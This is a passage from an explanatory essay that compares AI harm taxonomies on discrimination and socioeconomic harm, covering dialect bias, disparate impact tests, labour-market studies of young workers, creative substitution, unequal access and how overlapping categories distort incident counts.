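The rest may or may not be discrimination. A technical lead may earn more than a people manager for good reasons. But if references and CVs tend to describe women in warmer and less forceful words than equally able men, a model that recommends higher salaries for people described in forceful words will recommend lower salaries for women.

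### Does toxic language belong here?

Weidinger and colleagues count profanities, insults, threats, attacks on someone's identity and incitement to violence as hate speech and offensive language. A model can produce such language even in reply to a harmless prompt. Readers may be offended or distressed, or may act on the incitement. Testers measure this by sending a model many prompts and having people or a trained classifier score the replies. The scores depend on context, because a word that is a slur in one conversation may be a quotation or a term of pride in another.

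The DeepMind team reported that it was "straightforward" to get toxic statements out of Gopher. Developers have since trained their models to avoid such statements, but a low toxicity score gives little information about the other harms in this area. GPT-4's statements about African Americans in Hofmann's tests were all positive, so it would have passed a check for racist language.

The taxonomies differ on whether toxic language counts as discrimination. DeepMind's taxonomy and the MIT repository put the two in the same area, whereas the NIST profile and the taxonomy of government and company rules separate them.

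The case for grouping toxic language with discrimination is that abuse often targets people for who they are. A racial slur, for example, demeans a group, which Katzman et al. and Corvi et al. both treat as a representational harm. Toxic language and stereotypes also come from the same training text, and remedies for one can affect the other, since filters that remove abuse can also remove what minorities write about themselves.

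The case against counting threats and obscene insults as discrimination is that they can hurt a reader of any group and need not lower anyone's social standing. A chatbot that calls a user an idiot, for example, has been abusive without discriminating. Katzman and colleagues' definition requires harm to a group's standing, so most swearing and many threats would not qualify. A broad category also distorts totals, because a model that swears a lot would appear to have a discrimination problem.

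It seems better to divide toxic language, putting attacks on people because of their group under discrimination and other abuse under offensive or dangerous content. But a model can also direct ordinary insults at some groups more often than others. If it called Muslim users idiots twice as often as other users, the pattern would be unfair treatment even though no single insult mentioned religion. A paired test could detect this pattern, which would not show up in toxicity scores for individual replies.

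### Exclusionary norms

An exclusionary norm, such as defining a family as a married couple with children, harms the people it excludes even when the language isn't hostile. Weidinger and colleagues also cite a subtler case, phrases such as "women doctors", which imply that doctors are normally men.

The way software chooses words from a model's probabilities can make a common assumption look universal. Suppose 70 per cent of the definitions of a family in the training text mention a married couple, and a model learns this proportion exactly. If the software draws answers at random according to the model's probabilities, about 70 per cent of users will get such a definition. If it always picks the most probable answer, all of them will, even though the model has also learned the other definitions.

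Norms also keep changing after a model is trained. "Queer" was once only a slur, but many people now use it to describe themselves. A model trained on older text may still treat the word as an insult. Weidinger and colleagues fear that widely used models could slow such changes by repeating old assumptions.

This is the hardest of the four harms to measure. A paired test fails because every user gets the same answer, whatever their name or dialect. A tester can instead ask an open question hundreds of times and record who is missing from the answers, but needs a standard for how often each group should appear. If 15 per cent of the families in a country have a single parent, it is unclear whether single parents should appear in 15 per cent of a model's stories about families, in a larger share because they have been overlooked, or just in some of them.

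DeepMind's evidence is correspondingly thin. The 2022 paper's main example is that GPT-3 tended to answer questions with common names such as "America" when the right answer was a rarer one, such as a town in Namibia. That is a factual error, and it shows only indirectly how a model might overlook unusual people. The 2021 report cites software that had to label "Max" as "he" or "she", with no option for "they". This example fits the definition much better, but the software was not a large language model. Corvi's patterns of erasing, such as denying that a group exists or treating two groups as the same, would give testers something more specific to look for.

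### Worse performance for some languages and groups

Weidinger and colleagues distinguish unequal performance from exclusionary norms, under which a group is not treated as a valid category. Unequal performance includes poor answers in Javanese and software that recognises women less accurately than men. Software with no category for people who are neither men nor women applies an exclusionary norm.

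The main cause is a lack of text, sometimes because few documents in a language exist in digital form. Design choices also contribute. Software splits text into pieces before a model processes it, and Weidinger and colleagues note that the usual method suits English better than languages that build long words from many parts.

Some dialects of English are also scarce in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that texts in African American English make up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets. Later training can add to the disadvantage. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers in place of human raters, and reward models were on average 4 per cent less accurate on texts in the dialect. Training on those scores may make a language model less likely to use the dialect.

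Testers measure unequal performance by giving a model the same task in several languages or dialects and comparing the results. Kondapally and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave poorer responses to prompts in some English dialects, partly because the models understood those prompts less well. Such tests can underestimate the problem if they draw on real conversations, because many people switch to standard English when they know a machine will not understand them otherwise.

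None of these findings shows whether the gap has narrowed, because they concern training data, reward models and older chatbots. Finding out would require running the same test on successive models, and the answer would still depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 70 to 95 per cent in English and from 40 to 80 per cent in Javanese. The gap in accuracy halves, from 30 points to 15. But Javanese speakers go from getting twice as many wrong answers as English speakers (60 per cent against 30) to getting four times as many (20 against 5).

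### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two main ideas of discrimination, which roughly correspond to direct and indirect discrimination in Europe. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

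A paired test checks for disparate treatment by changing the name and seeing whether the decision changes. It can't detect disparate impact. For example, a model that marks down any CV with an employment gap would pass, because changing the name makes no difference. But if 100 men and 100 women apply, 10 of the men and 40 of the women have such a gap, and the model selects half of the applicants without a gap and a tenth of those with one, it selects 46 men and 34 women.

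American agencies have long used a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Here the ratio is 34 ÷ 46, or 0.74, so the model would fail. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs of CVs, the model would pass with a ratio of 32 ÷ 34, or 0.94, although the name changed the outcome in 60 pairs. An employer therefore needs to test both whether changing the name changes the outcome and whether selection rates differ between groups. The second test requires data on real applicants. It also requires a well-designed comparison, since Chen and Xiao produced a ratio of 0.39 by forbidding ties.

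The taxonomies define discrimination more broadly than the law does. They include stereotypes and erasure even when nobody has made a decision about anyone. They cover groups that a given country's law may not protect, such as speakers of a dialect. They also have no developed counterpart to the legal defence that a rule serves a legitimate need. A publisher may have good reason to reject editors who write poor English, but the only way to exclude such a rejection from a taxonomy's definition is to argue that it isn't "unfair".

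The taxonomies also differ from discrimination law on intent. A claim of disparate treatment generally depends on why the employer acted, and it is unclear how this applies when a model makes the choice and nobody at the company knew of the bias. The taxonomies avoid this problem because they are based on effects, and most of the discrimination risks in the MIT repository are coded as unintentional.

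In one respect, though, some taxonomies are narrower than the law. Shelby's team define allocative harm as something that happens to historically marginalised groups, and Corvi's framework depends on existing social hierarchies. Neither clearly covers a White man who loses an interview because a model favours Black or female candidates, as several models did in the recent audits. American law protects him, and the DeepMind definition would also cover him because it refers to sensitive traits and not only to disadvantaged groups. Gao and colleagues likewise regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

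## What do the taxonomies count as socioeconomic harm?

A language model can cause socioeconomic harm by working well, as the translator's case shows, whereas discrimination is usually a fault in the model. DeepMind's taxonomy covers these harms in its sixth area, with entries on inequality and job quality, creative work, and unequal access to benefits. Later schemes, including the MIT repository, added the concentration of economic power. Weidinger and colleagues warned that the harms in DeepMind's sixth area are less direct than those in the other five and depend on commercial and economic conditions that are hard to forecast.

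### Inequality and job quality

The first entry combines three possible harms: lost jobs, a wider gap between high and low incomes, and worse working conditions. Employers might use language models for tasks they now pay people to do, such as answering customers' questions, translating documents or writing code. Weidinger's team expected some people to lose their jobs this way, but thought widespread unemployment was unlikely in the short to medium term. They based this forecast on early uses of AI and on industrial robots.

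They were more worried about the jobs that would replace the old ones. Only a few might be well-paid "frontier" jobs, such as developing new technology, and many might be badly paid "last-mile" jobs, such as checking a model's output. If 10 highly paid and 90 badly paid jobs replaced 100 office jobs with middling pay, employment would stay the same but incomes would become more unequal.

The concern about worse working conditions drew on the example of warehouses, where robots had made some jobs safer and less tedious, but some people had to work faster, with less freedom and less human contact. Customer service staff might similarly spend their days checking a language model's answers.

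Weidinger and colleagues also described a better outcome in their 2021 report, in which employers train staff for more valuable work and wages rise. They thought the result would vary between industries and countries, depending on things like employees' bargaining rights. Most of the entry is therefore too conditional for any single finding to refute, but the unemployment forecast is specific enough to check.

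### Young workers in American payroll data

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a study they first released in August 2025. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how easily a language model could automate their tasks and divided them into five groups.

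They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is now about 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. That shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

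The 19 per cent measures the gap between the exposed occupations and the others, not the number of jobs lost. Suppose 50 people who would have joined the exposed occupations went into the others instead. Without that shift, the totals would have been 940 in the exposed occupations and 1,050 in the others, a shortfall of only 10 per cent. The shift nearly doubles the gap because each person is subtracted from one group and added to the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent.

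The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its AI model Claude to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand whole tasks to the model, and held steady or grew where users mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed, although the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

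### What else could explain the gap?

Iscenko and Millet (2026) responded to an earlier version of the study, calling the diagnosis that AI was to blame "flawed". One rival explanation is interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates affect employment overall but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. In the August 2026 version, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths almost unchanged, at about 18 percentage points. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries.

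Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When the team adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halved to about 9 points and was only marginally significant. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could account for part of the gap. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education also removes some of AI's own effect. The data aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

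The pandemic also complicates the timing. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took the most exposed occupations below their relative level in 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal would not explain.

It is also unclear how far the result applies outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights the survey. The evidence is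 therefore strongest for young people in white-collar industries and much weaker for the young workforce as a whole.

### Comparing firms that use chatbots with firms that don't

An occupation's exposure measures what AI could do there, not whether employers use it. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about AI use for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, first circulated in 2025. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and eleven exposed occupations, including journalism, software development and customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of pay and hours.

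The study used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time. If chatbot users' earnings rise by 8 per cent and other workers' by 7, the estimated effect is 1 percentage point. The actual estimates for earnings and hours were close to zero, and they ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The same was true of daily users.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had declined in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, as in America. But it had not declined more at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots. This is evidence against the idea that employers are replacing beginners with AI, because if they were, the employers that use AI most should have reduced their employment of young people most.

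However, the comparison does not measure effects that users and non-users share. If the spread of chatbots kept everyone's earnings 3 points lower than they would otherwise have been, the difference between the two groups would not change. A translation agency, for example, can lose work because its clients have started using chatbots, whether or not its own staff do. The records also stop in December 2024, before much of the recent improvement in AI.

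Four further studies use other comparisons. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses records that American employers must file with the government. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) covers hiring in France. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) examines multinational companies, and *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines people who had just left university.

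| Study | Groups compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker | Industries in each American state, by exposure to AI | Employment at ages 22 to 24 fell 12 per cent in the most exposed fifth over ten quarters and stayed stable in less exposed industries |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | French occupations by exposure, and firms by use of AI | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations; total employment did not differ significantly at firms that use AI intensively |
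| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI and of similar companies, in 41 countries | The junior share of staff fell, mainly because senior employment grew |
| Fairlie and Wu | American graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026, against earlier summers, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment |

Tucker's result makes it less likely that the American gap is specific to ADP's customers. But Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Some employers may have hired less in anticipation, or something else may have reduced hiring at the same time. Tucker estimates that interest rates and other monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, but not the sudden fall in hiring.

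Chandar and Klein Teeselink's result is a reason to interpret shares carefully. If a firm keeps its 40 junior employees and goes from 60 senior employees to 80, the junior share falls from 40 to 33 per cent even though no junior has lost a job. Beginners are worse off than if hiring had grown equally at both levels, but nobody has replaced them.

Fairlie and Wu's finding is compatible with the payroll data because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed. When they also counted graduates who want a job but are not looking for one, the unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still showed no significant increase in 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to a low rate of hiring across the economy. Low hiring hurts beginners most because they have no job to stay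 in. It does not by itself explain why beginners in exposed occupations fell behind other beginners, although exposed occupations do recruit more people straight from university.

The forecast of no widespread unemployment has therefore held up so far. The most plausible harm to date is a shortage of first jobs in some white-collar occupations, though it is uncertain how much of this AI has caused. DeepMind's entry describes people who lose existing jobs but does not mention people who are never hired. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* judges the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature. That seems right for claims about cause, but several independent sources now show that young people's hiring or employment has fallen more in work more exposed to AI.

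### Are the new jobs good ones?

There is much less evidence on DeepMind's greater worry, that most of the new jobs would be badly paid. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 6 per cent said they had got a kind of job that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The examples of new jobs were "AI data labeller" and "AI compliance specialist". The first is close to what Weidinger's team meant by last-mile work and the second is probably a professional job, so the combined figure does not show whether most new jobs are badly paid. The survey would also miss the main effect in the payroll data, since people rarely know that AI is the reason a job was never advertised.

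In Denmark, people who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did tended to move into better-paid work. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. This is the opposite of what DeepMind feared, but too few people changed occupation to raise chatbot users' average earnings. People who change occupation may also be more ambitious or better qualified than those who stay, whether or not they use a chatbot.

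Job transformation, in which the tasks within a job change, is the most common effect in recent research, according to ETF (2026), a literature review by the European Training Foundation. Among Danish chatbot users, about 8 per cent had taken on new tasks because of chatbots where their employer took no initiative, and about 17 per cent where it did. Weidinger's team expected some of these tasks, such as reviewing a chatbot's output, to be monotonous. Yet users whose employers encouraged chatbots were also more likely to report better work and greater job satisfaction.

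These reports don't rule out worse conditions elsewhere. About 85 per cent of Danish users spent the time they saved on other work tasks, which might mean more interesting work or just more work. A lawyer who chooses when to use a chatbot also has more control over their work than a call-centre employee whose manager sets the pace. To test DeepMind's concern, researchers would need to record workload, monitoring and control over tasks before and after an employer introduces the technology.

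### Creative work: copying and substitution

The entry on creative work concerns output that competes with an author's work without copying it. A model might write a detective story that borrows a novelist's style and kind of plot without copying any sentences. Copyright generally protects how an idea is expressed, not the idea itself, so the story may be legal. If enough readers accept it as a substitute, the novelist still loses sales. Weidinger and colleagues compare this to "patent-busting", in which a company makes a drug different enough from a patented one to be legal but similar enough to take its market.

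The taxonomies treat the reproduction of protected text as a separate problem from economic harm to authors. The distinction matters because either can happen without the other. Passable travel guides written by a model may put a guidebook author out of work even if no line is copied, while reproducing a page from a forgotten novel may not cost its author any sales.

In July 2026, a court gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over its copying of pirated books. An author could have a claim even if the copied book sold as well as ever. A writer whose work Anthropic never copied gets nothing from the settlement, even if their clients now use Claude. Although the settlement is probably the best-known sum in the dispute between authors and AI companies, it is therefore weak evidence for the harm in DeepMind's entry.

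Substitution is harder to demonstrate. Records of online work show machines replacing people in some writing and translation, and there are mild signs of falling demand for beginners. The Danish study found no significant effect on earnings in any of its eleven occupations, including journalism and marketing, but its pay records cover employees, and many translators, illustrators and novelists are self-employed. A newspaper can stop buying freelance articles without cutting its staff's salaries. The study also compares journalists who use chatbots with journalists who do not, and cheap machine-written text could reduce the income of both groups.

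Employment figures are a poor measure of earnings. In 2021, Weidinger's team cited an official US forecast that demand for translators would grow rapidly despite better software, partly because of demographic change. Translators could lose income even if that forecast is correct. Suppose machine translation halves the price clients will pay per page, and they order 50 per cent more pages in response. Translators then have more work but earn 25 per cent less in total (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). They may still earn more per hour if correcting a machine's draft takes less than half as long as translating from scratch. A useful study would therefore track prices, hours and income separately, and include people who have left the profession.

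The size of the harm also depends on whose interests count. The 2021 report points out that widely available imitations could give more people access to creative and educational material, just as cheaper drugs help patients. The shorter 2022 version omits this point and mentions only the losses.

### Unequal access to benefits

The third entry covers people who lack the internet connection, equipment, skills or language support to benefit from language models. The harm arises through a feedback loop in which well-off people use the technology to become more productive, and developers then build more products for them because those products sell. Weidinger and colleagues also noted that language technology can help people who cannot read or have learning disabilities, if they can get online.

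AI use has spread quickly but unevenly. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the figure is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Use also varies within rich countries. In a French central bank survey in early 2026, 64 per cent of firms with 20 to 49 employees used generative AI, compared with 83 per cent of those with at least 1,000 (Genre and Parpais, 2026).

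A gap in use does not prove that anyone is excluded. For 38 per cent of the French firms, the main obstacle was having no use for more AI rather than being unable to afford it. Use does not guarantee a benefit either, since only 31 per cent of the firms that used generative AI had already seen productivity gains. Counts of users also leave out differences in quality, because a Javanese speaker with a chatbot account counts as a user however poor the answers are.

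Employers also affect access. Among the Danish workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent had used one at work. The figure was 93 per cent at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained people to use them. A national average would hide this difference, though some of it may arise because employers invest in chatbots where they suit the work.

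A country can be harmed little by job losses and still be harmed by a lack of access. Workers in low-income countries are much less exposed to AI than those in high-income countries, partly because they do different kinds of work, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. A country of farmers and market traders may therefore lose few jobs to language models but also gain little from them. It would show little harm under the first entry in DeepMind's area, which covers jobs, but more under the third, which covers access. Adding the two into one score for "socioeconomic harm" would hide both results.

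### Concentration of economic power

DeepMind's taxonomy has no entry for concentrated economic power, even though Weidinger and colleagues observed that only a few research groups and application developers had access to large models, and that the same organisations often trained models and sold products based on them. The usual explanation for such concentration is that training a leading model is very expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, so a company with many customers has lower costs per customer than a small rival. It can also use its income to buy more computing power for the next model. Over time, a few companies may be able to set terms for everyone who depends on them.

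A company's size is harmful when customers pay more than they would in a competitive market, when suppliers have to accept worse terms, or when rivals with good products cannot reach buyers. Size alone is not a harm, since a company may be large simply because its product is better. Political influence is another possible harm, but it is much harder to quantify.

To measure market concentration, competition authorities often start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of companies' market shares. Four companies with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market give 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". The result depends on how one defines the market. These four companies might control all sales of chatbots but only a small part of the market for translation, where they compete with human translators.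 The index also leaves out ties between companies, such as a chipmaker's stake in a developer that buys its chips. Prices rising without an improvement in quality, or customers who want to change supplier but cannot, would be better evidence of harm.

Competition also affects who gains when AI replaces labour. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) found that firms were substituting AI for labour at a twentieth to a twenty-fifth of the cost. Work that used to cost a firm £100 in wages then costs £4 to £5 in payments to an AI company. The firm keeps the other £95 or so, or passes it on to customers as lower prices. An AI company with no competitors could charge almost £100 for the same work and keep most of the gain. The worker's loss would be the same in both cases, so a study of employment alone could not detect the difference.

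Research on jobs already depends partly on data from AI companies. Brynjolfsson's team used data that Anthropic chose to publish about conversations with its own model to separate uses that replace people from uses that help them. This reliance is a weakness even if Anthropic did not tamper with the data. If a few developers hold the best records of how people use AI, they also decide which economic effects outsiders can study.

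### Why is environmental harm in the same area?

Weidinger and colleagues grouped environmental and socioeconomic harms because both result from widespread use of a technology and neither is visible in a single model answer. They distinguish the energy used to run models, the emissions of products built on them, changes in people's behaviour, and the materials needed for hardware. The later effects in this list are harder to attribute, as are effects on employment. Efficiency gains can increase environmental harm, because cheaper computing may lead people to use more of it (Jevons' paradox). Environmental harm would be better treated as a separate area. Engineers can measure a data centre's electricity and water use directly, but no one can measure inequality that way. The people harmed may also have no economic connection with AI, and remedies such as cleaner power do not help workers, such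 as translators, who have lost clients.

### Why developers can't test for these harms

A tester can check a model for discrimination by changing only the name on a CV. The equivalent test for socioeconomic harm would need two copies of an economy, one with language models and one without. Researchers instead have to use less exposed occupations, firms that don't use AI, or earlier years as the comparison. AI may have affected these comparison groups too, for example when would-be programmers take other jobs.

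These harms also result from many decisions. A developer improves a model, a software company builds it into a translation tool, a publisher uses the tool to save money, and readers decide whether they mind the difference. Meanwhile, interest rates and the demand for books change. Employers' explanations for job cuts are not always reliable either. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) notes that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

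Testing each model separately would not help. Suppose five models all translate well enough for the publisher. If one disappeared, the publisher would switch to another and the translator would still have no work. Each developer could therefore show truthfully that its own model made no difference, even though the five together left the translator without a living. Withdrawing a biased model at least stops that model's biased decisions, but measuring lost work requires a comparison with a world in which none of the models exists, which no single developer can create or observe.

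Evidence from individual firms does not establish whether AI reduces total employment. A firm's records can show that a translator lost a contract, but not whether lower costs allowed another firm to hire an editor. Stevens points out that total employment may not fall even if firms replace labour with AI, because demand for people who can install and maintain AI systems might grow faster. DG Trésor describes the same two opposing effects and concludes that existing studies cannot determine the net effect.

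### Harm, or ordinary economic change?

Many economists would object that some of these entries describe competition rather than harm. New technology has always made some skills less valuable, and a change that hurts translators can help people who want to read foreign books. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that almost every breakthrough spreads its benefits and risks unevenly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that earlier waves of information technology eventually led to strong growth in employment and real wages, although some workers gained more than others.

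Suppose a translator loses £30,000 a year, and 10,000 readers each save £4 on books. The readers gain £40,000 in total, so society is £10,000 better off by this measure. The readers could compensate the translator in full and still come out ahead, but they almost certainly won't, so the translator is left with the loss.

If harm means any setback to someone's interests, the translator has been harmed even if the change is fair and beneficial overall. Calling it a harm does not imply that anyone acted wrongly or that a government should prevent it. Retraining or income support might address the translator's loss while preserving the wider benefits. The economists' objection is stronger against a taxonomy that lists losses and leaves out gains, because a reader could easily take a long list of losses as an overall judgment of the technology.

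The objection applies less to some entries than to others. A company blocking its rivals is not ordinary progress, and when people are shut out of a technology, no one obviously gains from their loss. For jobs and creative work, the disagreement is partly about timescale. A long-run rise in wages would be little comfort to someone who was 23 in 2026 and missed the usual start to a career. Researchers will need years of earnings records to find out whether such people catch up.

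## Where does one harm fall into several categories?

Discrimination and socioeconomic harm are especially hard to separate in hiring, because hiring decisions affect both how people are treated and what they earn. Suppose an employer uses a language model to score written applications out of 100 and interviews everyone who gets at least 60. The model takes a few points off applications written in African American English, a bias like the one that Hofmann's team and others found in tests. An applicant whose letter would have scored 63 in standard English gets 58 and no interview.

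### One hiring case in three taxonomies

The table files four parts of this case in DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, Shelby's taxonomy and the MIT repository's Domain Taxonomy.

| Part of the case | DeepMind | Shelby | MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model links the dialect with low ability | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Stereotyping and demeaning (representational) | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
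| The model understands the dialect less well | Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Alienation, increased labour, loss of service (quality of service) | Unequal performance across groups |
| A qualified applicant loses an interview | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Opportunity loss (allocative) | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| Speakers of the dialect have fewer jobs and lower incomes as a group | Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality | Macro socio-economic harms (social system) | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |

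Each taxonomy covers the whole case, but splits it across several categories. The case falls under three of DeepMind's entries, three of MIT's subdomains and four of Shelby's five main categories.

The last row fits less well than the others. DeepMind's entry on inequality is about automation, which changes the number and quality of jobs, whereas the biased model changes who gets them. MIT's definition refers to inequalities caused by "widespread use of AI", which would hardly cover one employer's model but would cover the same bias at hundreds of employers.

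The first two rows describe different faults that can lead to the same low score. In African American English, "I been running that store" can mean that the applicant has run it for a long time and still does. A model that interprets this as a past job has misunderstood the sentence. A model that interprets it correctly and still lowers the score is treating the dialect as a sign of low ability. A tester could distinguish the two faults by asking the model factual questions about each application, such as whether the applicant still works at the store. If the model answers equally well in both dialects but still scores one lower, misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. More training text in the dialect might reduce misunderstanding without stopping the model from treating the dialect as a sign of low ability.

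### Four sources of overlap

Some harms fall into several categories because a taxonomy divides its categories by more than one principle, as DeepMind's does. A chatbot that plays a submissive woman fits the discrimination area because of what it writes and the human-computer interaction area because people talk to it. Weidinger and colleagues put such stereotypes under human-computer interaction, although they call the result a representational harm. One of their examples is a product that let users choose between assistants called Jake (White), Darnell (Black) and Antonio (Hispanic). Anyone who looked for racial stereotypes only in the discrimination area would miss this example.

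Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) met a similar problem in *Not My Voice!*, a study of 35 incidents involving artificial speech. DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy associates impersonation with fraud, but people also imitate voices to sway elections or to taunt others online. Impersonation is a method and fraud is only one of its purposes, so a scheme that treats the two as one category has no clear place for a fake speech by a politician.

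Overlap also occurs when one harm causes another. A model that works badly in Javanese helps Javanese speakers less with their work, so they gain less from it economically. The poor answers count as unequal performance, and the missed income counts as unequal access to benefits. Either harm can happen without the other. A Javanese speaker who uses the model only to write birthday poems gets worse poems but loses no income, and an English speaker with no internet connection gets no economic benefit from the model, however good it is.

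A third source of overlap is scale, because the same loss can count once for a person and again for a group. The applicant loses one interview, but if many employers use similar models, speakers of the dialect become poorer as a group. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately included such overlaps. Their taxonomy classes a decline in someone's health as a physical harm and damage to public health as a societal one, and they note that the second is likely when the first affects many people.

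The remaining overlaps are only a matter of names, and this kind of confusion led Slattery and colleagues to build the MIT repository. Shelby's taxonomy, for example, lists "alienating social groups" as a representational harm and "alienation", which people may feel when a system keeps failing to understand them, as a quality-of-service harm. Different taxonomies also often use different names for much the same harm, such as "quality-of-service harm", "disparate performance", "unfair capability distribution" and "unequal performance across groups". Comparing definitions can clear up this confusion, but categories will still overlap where one harm causes another, as when poor service lowers incomes.

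### Links within DeepMind's own text

The 2022 paper connects its categories in at least eight places. The second column of the table gives the entry or area where the further harm would belong.

| Starting point | Further harm | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Lower performance for some groups | Inequality | Groups that the model serves badly miss its benefits, which prolongs existing inequities |
| Exclusionary norms | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | People who do not fit a norm may lose resources or suffer a demeaning portrayal |
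| Inferring sensitive information | Unfair discrimination | A guess about someone's sexual orientation can lead to discrimination even if it is wrong |
| False or misleading information | Exclusionary norms | A model that presents a majority opinion as fact marginalises minority views |
| Disinformation | Cyberattacks | False reports about computer security can distract specialists from real weaknesses |
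| Human-like chatbots | Privacy | People tell a human-like chatbot things they would otherwise keep to themselves |
| Removing toxic language | Unfair discrimination | Filters wrongly flag text by marginalised groups disproportionately often |
| Testing for stereotypes | Privacy | Some tests require more data about minorities, who pay for them with their privacy |

The last two connections come from remedies rather than from the original harms. Two of the six areas can also lead to the same result. Weidinger and colleagues name political polarisation as a possible effect of both misinformation and income inequality, so a rise in polarisation would not by itself show which category was responsible.

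### What one label per case hides

Suppose a coder classifies ten incidents. Two involve only discrimination, three involve only socioeconomic harm and five involve both. The total for each category depends on how the coder counts those five.

| Rule | Discrimination | Socioeconomic harm |
|---|---|---|
| One label, discrimination first | 7 | 3 |
| One label, socioeconomic harm first | 2 | 8 |
| Every label that fits | 7 | 8 |

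If each of the ten incidents gets only one label, the result depends on how the five that fit both categories are labelled. Counting those five as discrimination gives seven discrimination incidents and three socioeconomic ones, while counting them as socioeconomic harm gives two and eight. If each incident gets every label that fits, the totals are seven and eight, which add up to 15 because five incidents are counted twice.

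Neither single-label count shows that half the incidents involve both harms. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of incidents in both categories divided by the number in at least one, which here is 5/10, or 0.5. The index ranges from 0, when no incident is in both categories, to 1, when every incident in either category is also in the other. If a database recorded one label per incident one year and every applicable label the next, its count of socioeconomic harm could rise from 3 to 8 even if the incidents were the same.

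Slattery and colleagues state that many risks in the MIT repository span several domains or subdomains, but they file each one under the "single most relevant category". They would file AI-generated disinformation once, though they consider it relevant to both misinformation and malicious use. The repository's domain counts therefore depend on about 1,500 decisions about which category is most relevant, and the totals don't show which category was second best for each risk.

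In October 2026, a team that included five of the repository's authors published *Unmitigated?*, a study of corporate statements about AI (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026). It describes the same subdomains as "designed to be mutually exclusive", which contradicts the repository paper, published seven months earlier. In practice, the team allowed several labels per passage, but this would make sense even if the categories never overlapped, because a passage can mention several separate risks.

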